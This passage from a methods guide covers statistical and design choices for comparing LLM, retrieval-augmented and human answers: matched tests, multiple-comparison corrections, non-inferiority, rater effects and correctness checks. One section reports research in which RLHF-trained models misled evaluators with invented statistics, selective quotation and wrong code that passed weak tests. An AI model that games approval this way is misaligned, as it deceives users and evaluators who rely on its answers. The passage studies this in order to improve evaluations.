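If the two sources were equally good, each of the 14 questions on which they differed would be like a coin toss. The chance of two or fewer heads in 14 tosses is (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 0.0065. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.013. This is the exact McNemar test. The result is below the usual 0.05 threshold, which the same comparison narrowly missed with Fisher's test (p = 0.054).

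The same method works for the other comparisons. The second column gives the number of questions on which only the first source named received a tick, then the number on which only the second did.

| Comparison | Questions that differ | Fisher's p | McNemar's p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful: retrieval, GPT-4o | 12 to 2 | 0.054 | 0.013 |
| Helpful: human, GPT-4o | 15 to 3 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Helpful: retrieval, human | 4 to 6 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
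| Comprehensive: retrieval, GPT-4o | 15 to 4 | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| Comprehensive: human, GPT-4o | 17 to 10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Comprehensive: retrieval, human | 14 to 10 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Concise: retrieval, GPT-4o | 7 to 10 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Concise: human, GPT-4o | 8 to 10 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Concise: retrieval, human | 9 to 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Matching answers by question adds the most precision when two sources tend to succeed on the same questions. On helpfulness, retrieval led unaided GPT-4o by 10 questions out of 48, or 20.8 percentage points. The standard error of that lead is 9.5 points if the answers are treated as unrelated, but 7.2 points if they are matched. Human and unaided GPT-4o answers were both comprehensive on nine questions, slightly fewer than the ten expected by chance, so matching did not make that comparison more precise.

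Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends matched comparisons whenever two models answer the same questions, because they reduce the error without extra work. The paper's example understates the benefit. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, matching halves the variance of the difference, but Miller gives a reduction of one third. The same mistake in the sample-size example gives a requirement of 969 questions when about 727 would be enough.

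### Allowing for nine tests

When there is no real difference, a test with a threshold of 0.05 will still find one up to 5% of the time. Across nine independent tests, the chance of at least one such false finding would be 37% (1 − 0.95⁹). The nine Firefox tests are not independent, since they use the same answers, but the risk is still well above 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For nine tests the threshold becomes 0.05 / 9 = 0.0056. None of the McNemar p-values is below it, not even the two for helpfulness that looked convincing on their own.

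However, the exact McNemar test is conservative. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often several versions of the test would find a difference when none existed, in 9,595 scenarios. The exact version did so 2.0% of the time on average, well below the 5% that researchers accept. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%, so Fagerland and colleagues recommend it over the exact test.

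For helpfulness, the mid-p test gives p-values of 0.004 for human answers against unaided GPT-4o and 0.007 for retrieval-augmented answers against unaided GPT-4o. The first passes the Bonferroni threshold.

The choice of correction also affects the results. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among significant results. It ranks the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/9, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/9 and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. None of the exact p-values passes, but three mid-p values do, including retrieval against unaided GPT-4o on comprehensiveness (0.012). A researcher could therefore report no findings, one or three from the same ticks, depending on the test and the correction, which is a good reason to choose both before seeing the ratings.

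The correction should cover every comparison the team made, including those with uninteresting results. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this automatically by testing all pairs of models before it reports any. Alternatively, a team can name one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. If Correia and colleagues had named retrieval against unaided GPT-4o on helpfulness, the exact p-value of 0.013 would have been enough without correction.

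The 2026 OpenEvidence comparison had 20 main tests, one for each of four systems on five criteria, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.0025. OpenEvidence's leads would remain significant because their p-values were all below 0.001, but Claude Opus 4.8's deficit on verifiability would not, because its confidence interval (−16.6 to −0.6 points) barely excluded zero.

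### No significant difference is not equality

Human answers were helpful on 38 of the 48 questions and retrieval-augmented answers on 36, a difference of 4.2 percentage points. The p-value of 0.75 shows only that the data were insufficient to determine which was better. A confidence interval is more informative because it gives a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

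For matched ticks, Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, give the variance of the difference as

(d − D²) / n

where d is the share of questions on which the sources differ, D is the difference between them and n is the number of questions. Here d is 10/48 and D is −2/48, so the standard error is 6.6 points. The 95% interval is −4.2 ± 1.96 × 6.6, or about −17 to +9. Retrieval could be nine points better than Firefox's developers or 17 points worse. This is too wide a range to support the authors' suggestion that retrieval can match human answers.

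This mistake is easier to make in a small study. If the Firefox study had used half as many questions and found the same pattern, retrieval would have beaten unaided GPT-4o by 6 to 1 on helpfulness, with p = 0.125. Unaided GPT-4o would then have been comparable to retrieval, by the same reasoning used to call retrieval "comparable" to humans. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that removing participants does not make two groups more equal.

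Researchers were already making this mistake in the 1990s. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from that decade that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them (67%), the researchers based the claim of equivalence on a failure to find a significant difference.

No amount of data can show that two sources are exactly equal, because every estimate has some error. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* recommends asking instead whether the data rule out differences large enough to matter.

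### Non-inferiority and the number of questions

A team that wants to relieve busy developers may only need to show that retrieval-augmented answers are not much worse than the developers' own. In a non-inferiority test, the team first sets a margin, the largest loss in ratings it would accept. Retrieval is non-inferior if the whole confidence interval for the difference in ratings (retrieval minus human) lies above minus that margin.

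With a margin of 10 points, the team would accept up to ten fewer helpful answers per 100 questions in return for saving developers' time. The Firefox interval reaches −17, so the study does not establish non-inferiority at that margin, though it would at a margin of 20 points. Anyone who sets the margin after seeing the interval can therefore choose one that gives the result they want.

The number of questions needed, if the two sources are truly equal, is roughly

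n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / m²

where m is the margin. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of success, which statisticians call 80% power. If human and retrieval-augmented answers differ as often as they did in the Firefox study, a 10-point margin needs 7.85 × 0.208 / 0.01, or about 165 questions. A 15-point margin needs about 73, and a 5-point margin about 655.

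The number of questions needed rises quickly if retrieval is slightly worse. If its true deficit is the 4.2 points observed, only 5.8 points remain before the 10-point margin, and the study needs about 480 questions. A team that expects a small deficit should include it when calculating the sample size.

Hengelbrock and colleagues describe a hospital study with the same structure. Neurologists assess each stroke patient twice on the same day, once in person and once by video, to test whether the video assessments are correct nearly as often. Assuming that the two assessments would differ for 20% of patients, the researchers needed 507 patients for a 5-point margin. This is fewer than the 655 above mainly because they accepted a 5% risk of wrongly declaring non-inferiority, whereas the 95% interval allows 2.5%.

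Missing ratings increase the required sample size. If one of the two assessments were missing for 20% of patients, the original method would need 634 patients because it discards incomplete pairs, while a method that also uses those pairs would need 590. Both figures assume that whether a rating is missing does not depend on the quality of the answer. That assumption is doubtful for the Firefox ratings, where at least one engineer left the choices blank because all three answers were bad.

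Frequent ties reduce the number of questions needed to detect a given margin between two sources. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested whether an automated system could plant factual errors in answers as well as a human expert. Two evaluators compared 100 pairs of texts without knowing which was which, and 85% of the results were ties. If only 15% of questions separated two sources, detecting a 10-point margin would take about 118 questions instead of 165. But the 100 pairs came from 20 questions, with five versions of each answer, so they contain less information than 100 separate questions would.

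### Testing the choices among three answers

The engineers' choices among the three answers need a different test, the chi-squared test. If engineers had no preference, each source would receive about a third of the choices, and the test measures how far the counts depart from that. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Chosen as | Human | GPT-4o alone | Retrieval | Chi-squared | p |
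|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most helpful | 13 | 10 | 20 | 3.67 | 0.16 |
| Most comprehensive | 9 | 10 | 24 | 9.81 | 0.007 |
| Most concise | 14 | 15 | 13 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| Preferred in practice | 15 | 11 | 17 | 1.30 | 0.52 |

If engineers had no preference, each source would be expected to be chosen as the preferred answer 43/3 = 14.33 times. Squaring each source's distance from 14.33, dividing by 14.33 and adding the results gives 0.03 + 0.78 + 0.50 = 1.30 (the terms are rounded). Counts at least this uneven would then occur 52% of the time, so the study gives little evidence that engineers prefer any of the three sources. Engineers chose the retrieval-augmented answer only two more times out of 43 than the human answer, a difference of about 5 percentage points with a 95% interval from about −21 to +30.

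The evidence on comprehensiveness is much stronger. The result remains significant after correcting for the four tests in this table (threshold 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125), but not after correcting for all 13 tests, including the earlier nine (0.05 / 13 = 0.0038).

A significant result and a non-significant one can come from similar patterns of ratings, so the two p-values do not show that engineers find retrieval more comprehensive but don't value this enough to prefer it. The direct test is to count the questions on which an engineer chose retrieval for one quality but not for the other. That requires the individual ratings, and Correia and colleagues refer readers to their supplementary material for the complete data.

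### Several ratings from one person or on one question

All the tests so far treat the 48 questions as independent, but eight engineers judged six each. If one engineer always marks GPT-4o down for sounding certain, that preference could account for several of the retrieval system's 12 wins, and a different panel might not share it.

A cautious check counts each engineer once, by which source did better on that engineer's questions. If all eight favoured retrieval over unaided GPT-4o, the exact p-value would be 2/2⁸ = 0.008. If seven did, it would be 0.07. The published totals do not show how the wins were distributed across engineers, so the p-values in the earlier tables may be too small.

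Repeated ratings of one question cause a similar problem. Suppose three engineers each compare two answers to each of 100 questions, always agree with one another, and prefer each source half the time. They produce 300 ratings but only 100 independent results. Treating all 300 as independent gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, when the correct figure is 5. Miller found an even larger difference on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where allowing for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error.

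A mixed-effects model handles the problem by giving questions and raters their own terms:

rating = average + source + question + rater + rater's leaning + remaining error

The "source" term is the effect the study is designed to estimate. The "question" and "rater" terms adjust for easy questions and strict raters. A rater's leaning is how much more that person likes one source than the panel does. For yes-or-no ticks, the same terms predict the log odds of a tick. The model estimates how much questions and raters vary, then widens or narrows the interval for the source accordingly. Similar models have long been used in educational testing, where a student's mark depends partly on who marks the essay (*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) gives a brief account).

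When every rater judges all the sources, differences in strictness largely cancel out, but a rater's leaning towards one source does not. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) shows why the last rater term matters. Six senior diabetes clinicians wrote answers to 144 questions about patients' glucose readings, and a retrieval-augmented system using GPT-5.1 answered the same questions. Three of the clinicians then rated each answer without knowing its source, and nobody rated their own. From these 864 ratings, the team estimated that the system's answers scored 0.78 points higher on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.87.

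The team's model accounted for the patient case and each rater's strictness, but not for how much each rater favoured the system. If that preference varied among the clinicians with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the interval would widen to about 0.53 to 1.04. The system would still be clearly ahead, but the study would be much less precise than it appears. The same six people also wrote all the human answers, so we cannot learn how other clinicians would have written by collecting more ratings.

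Researchers can check whether individual raters lean towards one type of answer by reporting the difference in scores for each rater separately. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) does this for simulated hearing consultations. Over 28 cases, one rater gave the AI consultations an average of 4.81 and the human ones 3.62. If all the raters show a similar gap, readers can be more confident that new raters would too.

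Resampling is an alternative that needs fewer assumptions. For the Firefox ticks, a program would draw 48 questions at random from the original 48, allowing repeats, and keep all the ratings for each one, because drawing single ratings would break up the matched sets. It would calculate the difference between two sources, repeat the process perhaps 10,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions, because its paraphrases of each question are not independent.

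The program can then resample raters instead of questions. Feng and colleagues did both, and the interval for OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy ran from 18.4 to 30.8 points when they resampled questions and from 18.4 to 30.7 when they resampled physicians. The lead therefore does not seem to depend on a few enthusiastic physicians.

The results for Claude Opus 4.8 are odder. Its win difference on accuracy moved from −1.5 in the main analysis to −7.5 in the analysis by physician and became significant, although resampling should change the interval and leave the estimate nearly the same. The analysis by physician probably omitted an adjustment made in the main analysis, which gave every pairing equal weight because OpenEvidence appeared in more comparisons than the other systems. With equal weights, the four systems' win differences must add up to zero. They do in the main analysis, but they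 add up to −10.4 in the analysis by physician.

With only eight raters, both methods give poor estimates of how much raters differ, and adding questions does not solve the problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about LLM judges.

### Ranking sources with Bradley–Terry

When raters compare sources in pairs, researchers often turn the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, the basis of the length adjustment in the previous section. Without that adjustment, the model gives each source i a strength sᵢ and assumes that

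P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose retrieval beats the human answers in 60 of 100 comparisons, and the human answers beat a general LLM in 60 of 100. Strengths of 9 for retrieval, 6 for the human answers and 4 for the general LLM fit these results, since 9/(9+6) and 6/(6+4) are both 60%. The model predicts that retrieval would beat the general LLM in 9/(9+4), or 69%, of comparisons, even if nobody has compared them. This is useful when there are too many sources to test every pair.

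The formula doesn't allow for ties. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) counts a tie as half a win for each side, so 100 ties have the same effect as 50 wins each. The Davidson model distinguishes these cases by adding a term for how often ties occur. Feng and colleagues fitted it to their physicians' choices, but called the resulting ranking exploratory because such models rely on strong assumptions.

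One assumption is that sources can be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. Suppose the first two results above hold, but the general LLM beats retrieval in 60 of 100 comparisons. Each source has then won 100 of its 200 comparisons, so the model gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, even though each pair actually split 60 to 40. Researchers should therefore report the win rate for each pair beside any ranking.

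A ranking can also hide disagreement between raters. Suppose engineers who work on Firefox's interface prefer retrieval-augmented answers to human ones in 48 of 60 comparisons, while build engineers prefer them in only 8 of 40. The retrieval-augmented answers win 56 of 100 comparisons overall, so a ranking would put them narrowly first, even though the build engineers prefer human answers by four to one. The team should probably offer the system only to the interface engineers.

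Some versions of the model allow for such differences. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) adds parameters for each annotator. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) estimates a shared ranking and how each judge departs from it. These models need many ratings from each judge, so a study with a panel of eight engineers would do better to report each engineer's results in a table.

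### What to fix before collecting ratings

The team should write down its analysis, date it and make it public before the first rater begins. The plan should settle:

- The main comparison and the main criterion, such as retrieval against human answers on helpfulness. Everything else is exploratory or subject to a named correction.
- Whether the aim is to show that one source is better or that it is not much worse. In the second case, the people who will live with the decision should set the margin.
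- The exact test or model, including the version of McNemar's test and what the program will resample.
- The treatment of ties, blank choices and careless ratings. Feng and colleagues, for example, excluded ratings that took less than ten seconds, which removed 18.
- The number of questions and the number of raters.

A study needs enough raters as well as enough questions. The figure of 165 questions applies only if no rater leans towards either source. If raters' leanings have a standard deviation of 10 points, eight engineers rating 165 questions would have only about a 52% chance of establishing non-inferiority at a 10-point margin, even if the retrieval-augmented answers were as good as the human ones. Thirty engineers rating eight questions each, 240 in all, would have about an 84% chance.

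A small pilot can show how often the sources differ and how much the raters differ. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a pilot for automated judges for the same reason. The team can then simulate ratings with a known difference between the sources and check that the planned analysis recovers it. This makes mistakes such as a missing weight much easier to find.

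## Checking whether preferred answers are correct and useful

Even a large, well-analysed preference study can favour wrong answers if the raters do not notice the errors. The best-known example is *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), which compares ChatGPT's answers with the accepted human answers on Stack Overflow. It first appeared in 2023 and tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. It includes a manual analysis of 517 answers and a separate user study with 12 programmers.

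### Errors in ChatGPT's answers, and who noticed them

For the manual analysis, two researchers marked errors sentence by sentence, checking ChatGPT's answers against the accepted ones, official documentation and other online sources. Their agreement on an early batch was low (kappa 0.45), so they merged and redefined their categories until kappa reached 0.83, then divided the remaining answers between them. The work took about 216 person-hours, or 25 minutes per answer.

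They found at least one error in 52% of the answers and unnecessary material in 77%. In 54% of the wrong answers, ChatGPT had misunderstood the question or a concept in it. Of the errors in code, 48% involved faulty logic, 39% involved functions that did not exist or did something else, and only 2% were syntax errors, which a computer reports at once. Errors were more common in answers to questions posted after ChatGPT's release (58%) than to older ones (47%). The 52% does not show how serious the errors were, because it includes both answers with one misused term and answers whose code fails.

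In the user study, 12 people, 11 of them students, compared ChatGPT's answer with the human one on up to eight of the same questions. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong. Participants had 20 minutes, enough for about five questions. They could search the web and run code, but could not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Both answers had the same formatting, but participants identified ChatGPT's about 81% of the time.

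Participants preferred the human answer in 65% of comparisons and ChatGPT's in 35%. They failed to recognise wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time, which is good evidence that programmers miss errors. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong, but this is weak evidence that they prefer wrong answers to right ones. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so people who ignored correctness completely would have picked a wrong one in about 63% of the cases where they preferred ChatGPT. The 77% is consistent with 17 answers out of 22, and chance alone would produce at least 17 about 11% of the time. Participants also rated the human answers as more correct on average, at 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's.

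None of these percentages should be quoted for a current model. Newer models still seem to be wordy, judging by the 2026 hardware study by Hu and colleagues, but that study gives no comparable error rate. A team that needs an error rate for a new model will have to measure it on its own questions.

### Why raters miss errors

Seven of the 12 programmers said ChatGPT's logical, readable explanations had convinced them that a wrong answer was right. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching errors in answers about it. Participants often missed errors they could find only by running the code or reading long documentation. They had 20 minutes for about ten answers, or about two minutes each.

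Experts also use signs of doubt in an answer's wording to decide what to check. In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT used tentative words such as "perhaps" about 10% less often than people on Stack Overflow did.

How a model is trained can widen the gap between approval and correctness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to write answers that the second scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured approval and correctness separately before and after such training, using two small models with seven billion parameters each.

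One model answered questions about long passages, and 35 people with experience of close reading had three minutes to judge each answer. A second model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. The researchers already knew which answers were correct. They relied on readers who had no time limit for the passages, and on an average of 34 tests for each program.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
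|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preference votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained model defended wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotation and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they were not being lazy.

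The programming result comes partly from the study's design, because the reward was modelled on the evaluators' habit of running a few easy tests. The result in the second row of the table is more worrying for preference studies, because its reward came from ordinary votes between chatbot answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate and misled people much less often.

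A simple calculation shows what this could do to a comparison. Raters approve of an answer if it is right and they accept it, or if it is wrong and they miss the error:

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × m

where c is the share of answers that are correct, a is the share of correct answers that raters accept, and m is the share of wrong answers that they accept. Suppose two systems are each correct half the time and raters accept 90% of the correct answers. If raters accept 30% of the first system's wrong answers and 48% of the second's, approval is 60% for the first and 69% for the second. The nine-point lead comes entirely from more convincing mistakes.

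The passages and programs had known answers, and the evaluators were not senior specialists, so the rates for Firefox engineers could be much lower. But in newer work, too, preference does not always match accuracy. In the 2026 experiment, the style of AI advice that people liked best did not reliably improve their ability to judge claims.

### Three sources marked against hospital guidelines

A study can avoid the problem by marking answers against a key. *Development and Testing of Retrieval Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* (Ke, Jin and colleagues, 2024) did this for the instructions that doctors give before surgery. Four junior doctors in Singapore each gave six kinds of instruction for each of 14 patient cases, a total of 336 answers. Four general LLMs also produced 336, or 84 each. The same models with retrieval from 35 hospital guidelines produced 588, of which 336 came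 from GPT-4 and 84 from each of the others.

These unequal numbers make the overall accuracy figures misleading. Retrieval-augmented answers were correct 79.9% of the time and general-LLM answers 68.2%, but the retrieval-augmented set includes four times as many answers from the strongest model as from any other. If each model counts equally, retrieval raises accuracy by only about three points, from 68.2% to 71.4%. Retrieval raised accuracy by ten points for GPT-4 and six for GPT-3.5, made almost no difference for Llama 2 7B, and lowered accuracy by about five points for Llama 2 13B. The system retrieved ten passages of up to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each, but Llama 2 accepts only about 4,000 tokens, so the Llama models may not have received all the text.

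The fairer comparison is between the doctors and the two versions of GPT-4, a model that is now old.

| Instruction | Junior doctors | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Carbohydrate drinks before surgery | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Medication | 98% | 86% | 93% |
| Tasks for the care team | 86% | 79% | 91% |
| Treatment needed before surgery | 68% | 50% | 84% |
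| Whether to delay surgery | 91% | 86% | 100% |
| All | 86.3% | 81.0% | 91.4% |

Retrieval helped most with treatment before surgery, where hospitals have their own referral rules. The doctors still did best on medication, but the overall score doesn't show this.

Ke and colleagues call GPT-4 with retrieval "non-inferior" to the doctors based on a chi-squared test with p = 0.61, but they set no margin. The same test on their own totals gives a p-value of about 0.05. If all the answers were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-4's lead would run from about 0.3 to 9.8 points, which would satisfy any non-inferiority margin. But the answers came from only 14 cases, so the true uncertainty is much larger.

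### What a key catches and misses

Raters can use an answer key to catch errors that sound plausible and to hold a blunt doctor and a fluent model to the same standard, without knowing who wrote each answer. But the key is only as reliable as the document it is based on. Here, both the key and the retrieval corpus came from the guidelines, so the retrieval-augmented system had an advantage wherever a guideline recommended one of several reasonable options.

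Grading by percentage accuracy can also pass answers with serious omissions, as the published example shows. The patient has severe sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing during sleep, and poorly controlled diabetes. The answer key lists four tasks for the care team: schedule the operation for the morning, check her blood sugar that day, have her bring her breathing machine, and book a bed with close monitoring. An answer counted as correct if it was at least 75% accurate. If graders gave the four tasks equal weight, an answer would pass whether it left out the breathing machine, which could be dangerous, or the morning slot, which might only be inconvenient.

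Grading against a key can also miss unnecessary additions. Under medication, the key's only instruction is for the patient to bring her inhaler. GPT-4 with retrieval included that instruction but added another, to withhold her diabetes drugs on the morning of surgery, although her notes list no diabetes drugs. A grader looking only for the expected item would give this answer full marks.

The team addressed some of these problems in a follow-up with ten models, *Retrieval Augmented Generation for 10 Large Language Models and its Generalizability* (Ke, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Graders accepted both answers where the evidence was unclear, and marked any answer with a critical error as wrong, whatever else it contained. Overall, the doctors and the best retrieval system did not differ significantly, and moving the pass mark to 65% or 85% did not change that result.

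In the follow-up's main result, GPT-4 with international guidelines judged patients' fitness for surgery correctly 96.4% of the time, compared with 86.6% for doctors. GPT-4 without retrieval scored 92.9%, or 13 of the 14 cases, and scored the same with the hospital's own guidelines. The international guidelines therefore added 3.5 points, which is half a case.

An answer key works best for questions with a definite answer. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) used 150 yes-or-no questions and found that retrieval raised the accuracy of smaller models by up to 30%. In rheumatology, *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance* (2026) also found the most consistent gains among small models. The Llama results above showed the opposite, and the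 18-expert medical study found slightly more errors with retrieval, so the effect on correctness has to be tested for each system.

### Checks to add to a preference study

Most teams cannot write a complete answer key for open-ended questions, but they can check a random sample of answers. The checker should be an expert who did not rate those answers and does not know their sources.

A team checking the answers would first divide each one into separate claims and mark each claim as right, wrong or impossible to settle. It would also need to grade the severity of every wrong claim. For Firefox, the grades could be "harmless", "wastes the asker's time", "makes the solution fail" and "could destroy work or create a security risk". Kabir and colleagues needed 25 minutes per answer. At that rate, checking all 156 answers in the Firefox study would take 65 hours, so a team might check only a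 quarter of the questions.

The team can then compare the errors with the raters' preferences. Suppose that in 100 comparisons both answers are right 60 times, both are wrong 15 times and only one is right 25 times. If raters preferred the wrong answer in ten of those 25, correctness had little influence on their choices even when only one answer was right. An overall accuracy rate for each source would not show this.

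The checker should run code and commands in a clean copy of the project, using the version the asker had. This would have exposed GPT-4o's invented build flag within seconds. The checker should also test whether the answer solves the problem, because a build can finish without an error message and still be slow. They should write this test before seeing any answer, so that the answers don't influence which cases they try. For the slow build, the test would be to compare the Speedometer score before and after the change.

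The separate citation check described earlier should produce two figures: the share of citations that support their claims, and the share of claims that have a supporting citation. An answer with ten claims and four citations, three of which support their claims, scores 75% on the first and 30% on the second. Retrieval-augmented answers need this check too. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, reports that retrieval-based legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to at least one in six test queries, although legal research companies had promoted such tools as avoiding hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) give the full results.

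Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. Before reading the answers, an expert should list what would be dangerous to leave out. For example, an answer about restoring an older version of source code should warn if the command deletes unsaved changes. Kabir and colleagues concluded from their word counts that people on Stack Overflow warned about side effects more often than ChatGPT did, so this check may matter more for machine answers.

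### Whether the answers help people do the work

To find out whether an answer is useful, researchers have to measure how well people complete a task with it. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Which is a better programming assistant?*, gave 44 students programming tasks and let 23 use ChatGPT and 21 use Stack Overflow. The ChatGPT group scored higher on algorithms (38.7 versus 5.0 out of 100) and on using software libraries (56.2 versus 27.4), but lower on debugging (65.9 versus 84.2). The researchers matched the groups by experience instead of assigning people at random, and the version of ChatGPT is long out of date. Still, the results show that an assistant can be useful for one kind of question and a poor choice for another.

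*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial closer to the three-way design. It involved 127 law students and six tasks, such as writing to a client or analysing a legal complaint. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), each student did two tasks without AI, two with Vincent AI, a retrieval-based legal tool, and two with o1-preview, a general reasoning model from OpenAI. Both are 2024 products. The table gives results from the 2025 working paper, as reported in LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025).

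| Compared with no AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of the six tasks | 8% to 15% | About 10% to 28% |
| Time saved, on five of the six tasks | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Hallucinations in all the students' work | 3 | 11 |

Both tools helped in different ways. Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis on three tasks, while those who used Vincent AI introduced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. If every student finished, each condition produced 254 pieces of work, so even o1-preview's 11 hallucinations were uncommon. A law firm might still consider one invented case worse than several paragraphs of shallow analysis.

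Most of the gains in quality came from clarity, organisation and professionalism, while the evidence on accuracy was mixed. The graders were still judging written work, so polished writing may have impressed them as it does raters in a preference study, though it is less likely to have affected the measurements of time.

The working paper also reports that Vincent AI raised productivity by 38% to 115%, and the journal version reports increases of 50% to 130% across the two tools. If productivity means quality per hour, Vincent AI's largest time saving and largest quality gain would together raise it by 83% (1.15 / 0.63 = 1.83). The higher figures must come from another calculation, perhaps an average of each student's ratio, so the separate results for time and quality are safer to quote.

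Like other comparisons between products, the trial cannot isolate the effect of retrieval, because Vincent AI also used a different model and supplied ready-made prompts. The vendors gave the students free access but did not fund the research.

An earlier trial by some of the same researchers, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and unevenly. The form of the help also matters. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints to work on. AI highlighting cut the time needed by 30% with no loss of quality, while AI summaries made no measurable difference. Raters comparing the two might easily have preferred the summaries.

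A Firefox trial could give newcomers the same broken build and randomly assign each one an answer from a colleague, GPT-4o or the retrieval system. The team would record whether the build worked within an hour, how long it took and whether a senior developer had to step in. The analysis would have to include people who never succeed, because otherwise an answer that helps only the quickest newcomers would appear to work fast. The trial would need about 118 people per group to detect a rise in success from 70% to 85% with 80% power. It would need fewer if each person did several tasks with answers from different sources, as in the legal trial.

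### When a preference rating is enough

Few decisions justify a trial of this size. A preference rating is enough when an expert has already confirmed that the answers are correct and the team only has to choose between styles, lengths or layouts. It is also enough for narrowing ten prompts down to two before a proper check, and for predicting developers' choice of assistant, since people often choose on first impressions.

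Preference can also substitute for a check of correctness if errors are obvious and do little harm. If a wrong command fails immediately and changes nothing, the asker loses a minute. The same rating would be poor grounds for using a system that advises on security settings or medication, where an error may go unnoticed until it causes harm.

A team that is unsure whether its raters prefer correct answers can test them on, say, 30 pairs in which one answer is known to be wrong. If the raters choose the correct answer in all 30, their true rate of wrong choices is probably below 10%. If they choose the wrong answer in eight of them, the team needs to check answers for correctness before it relies on the win rate.
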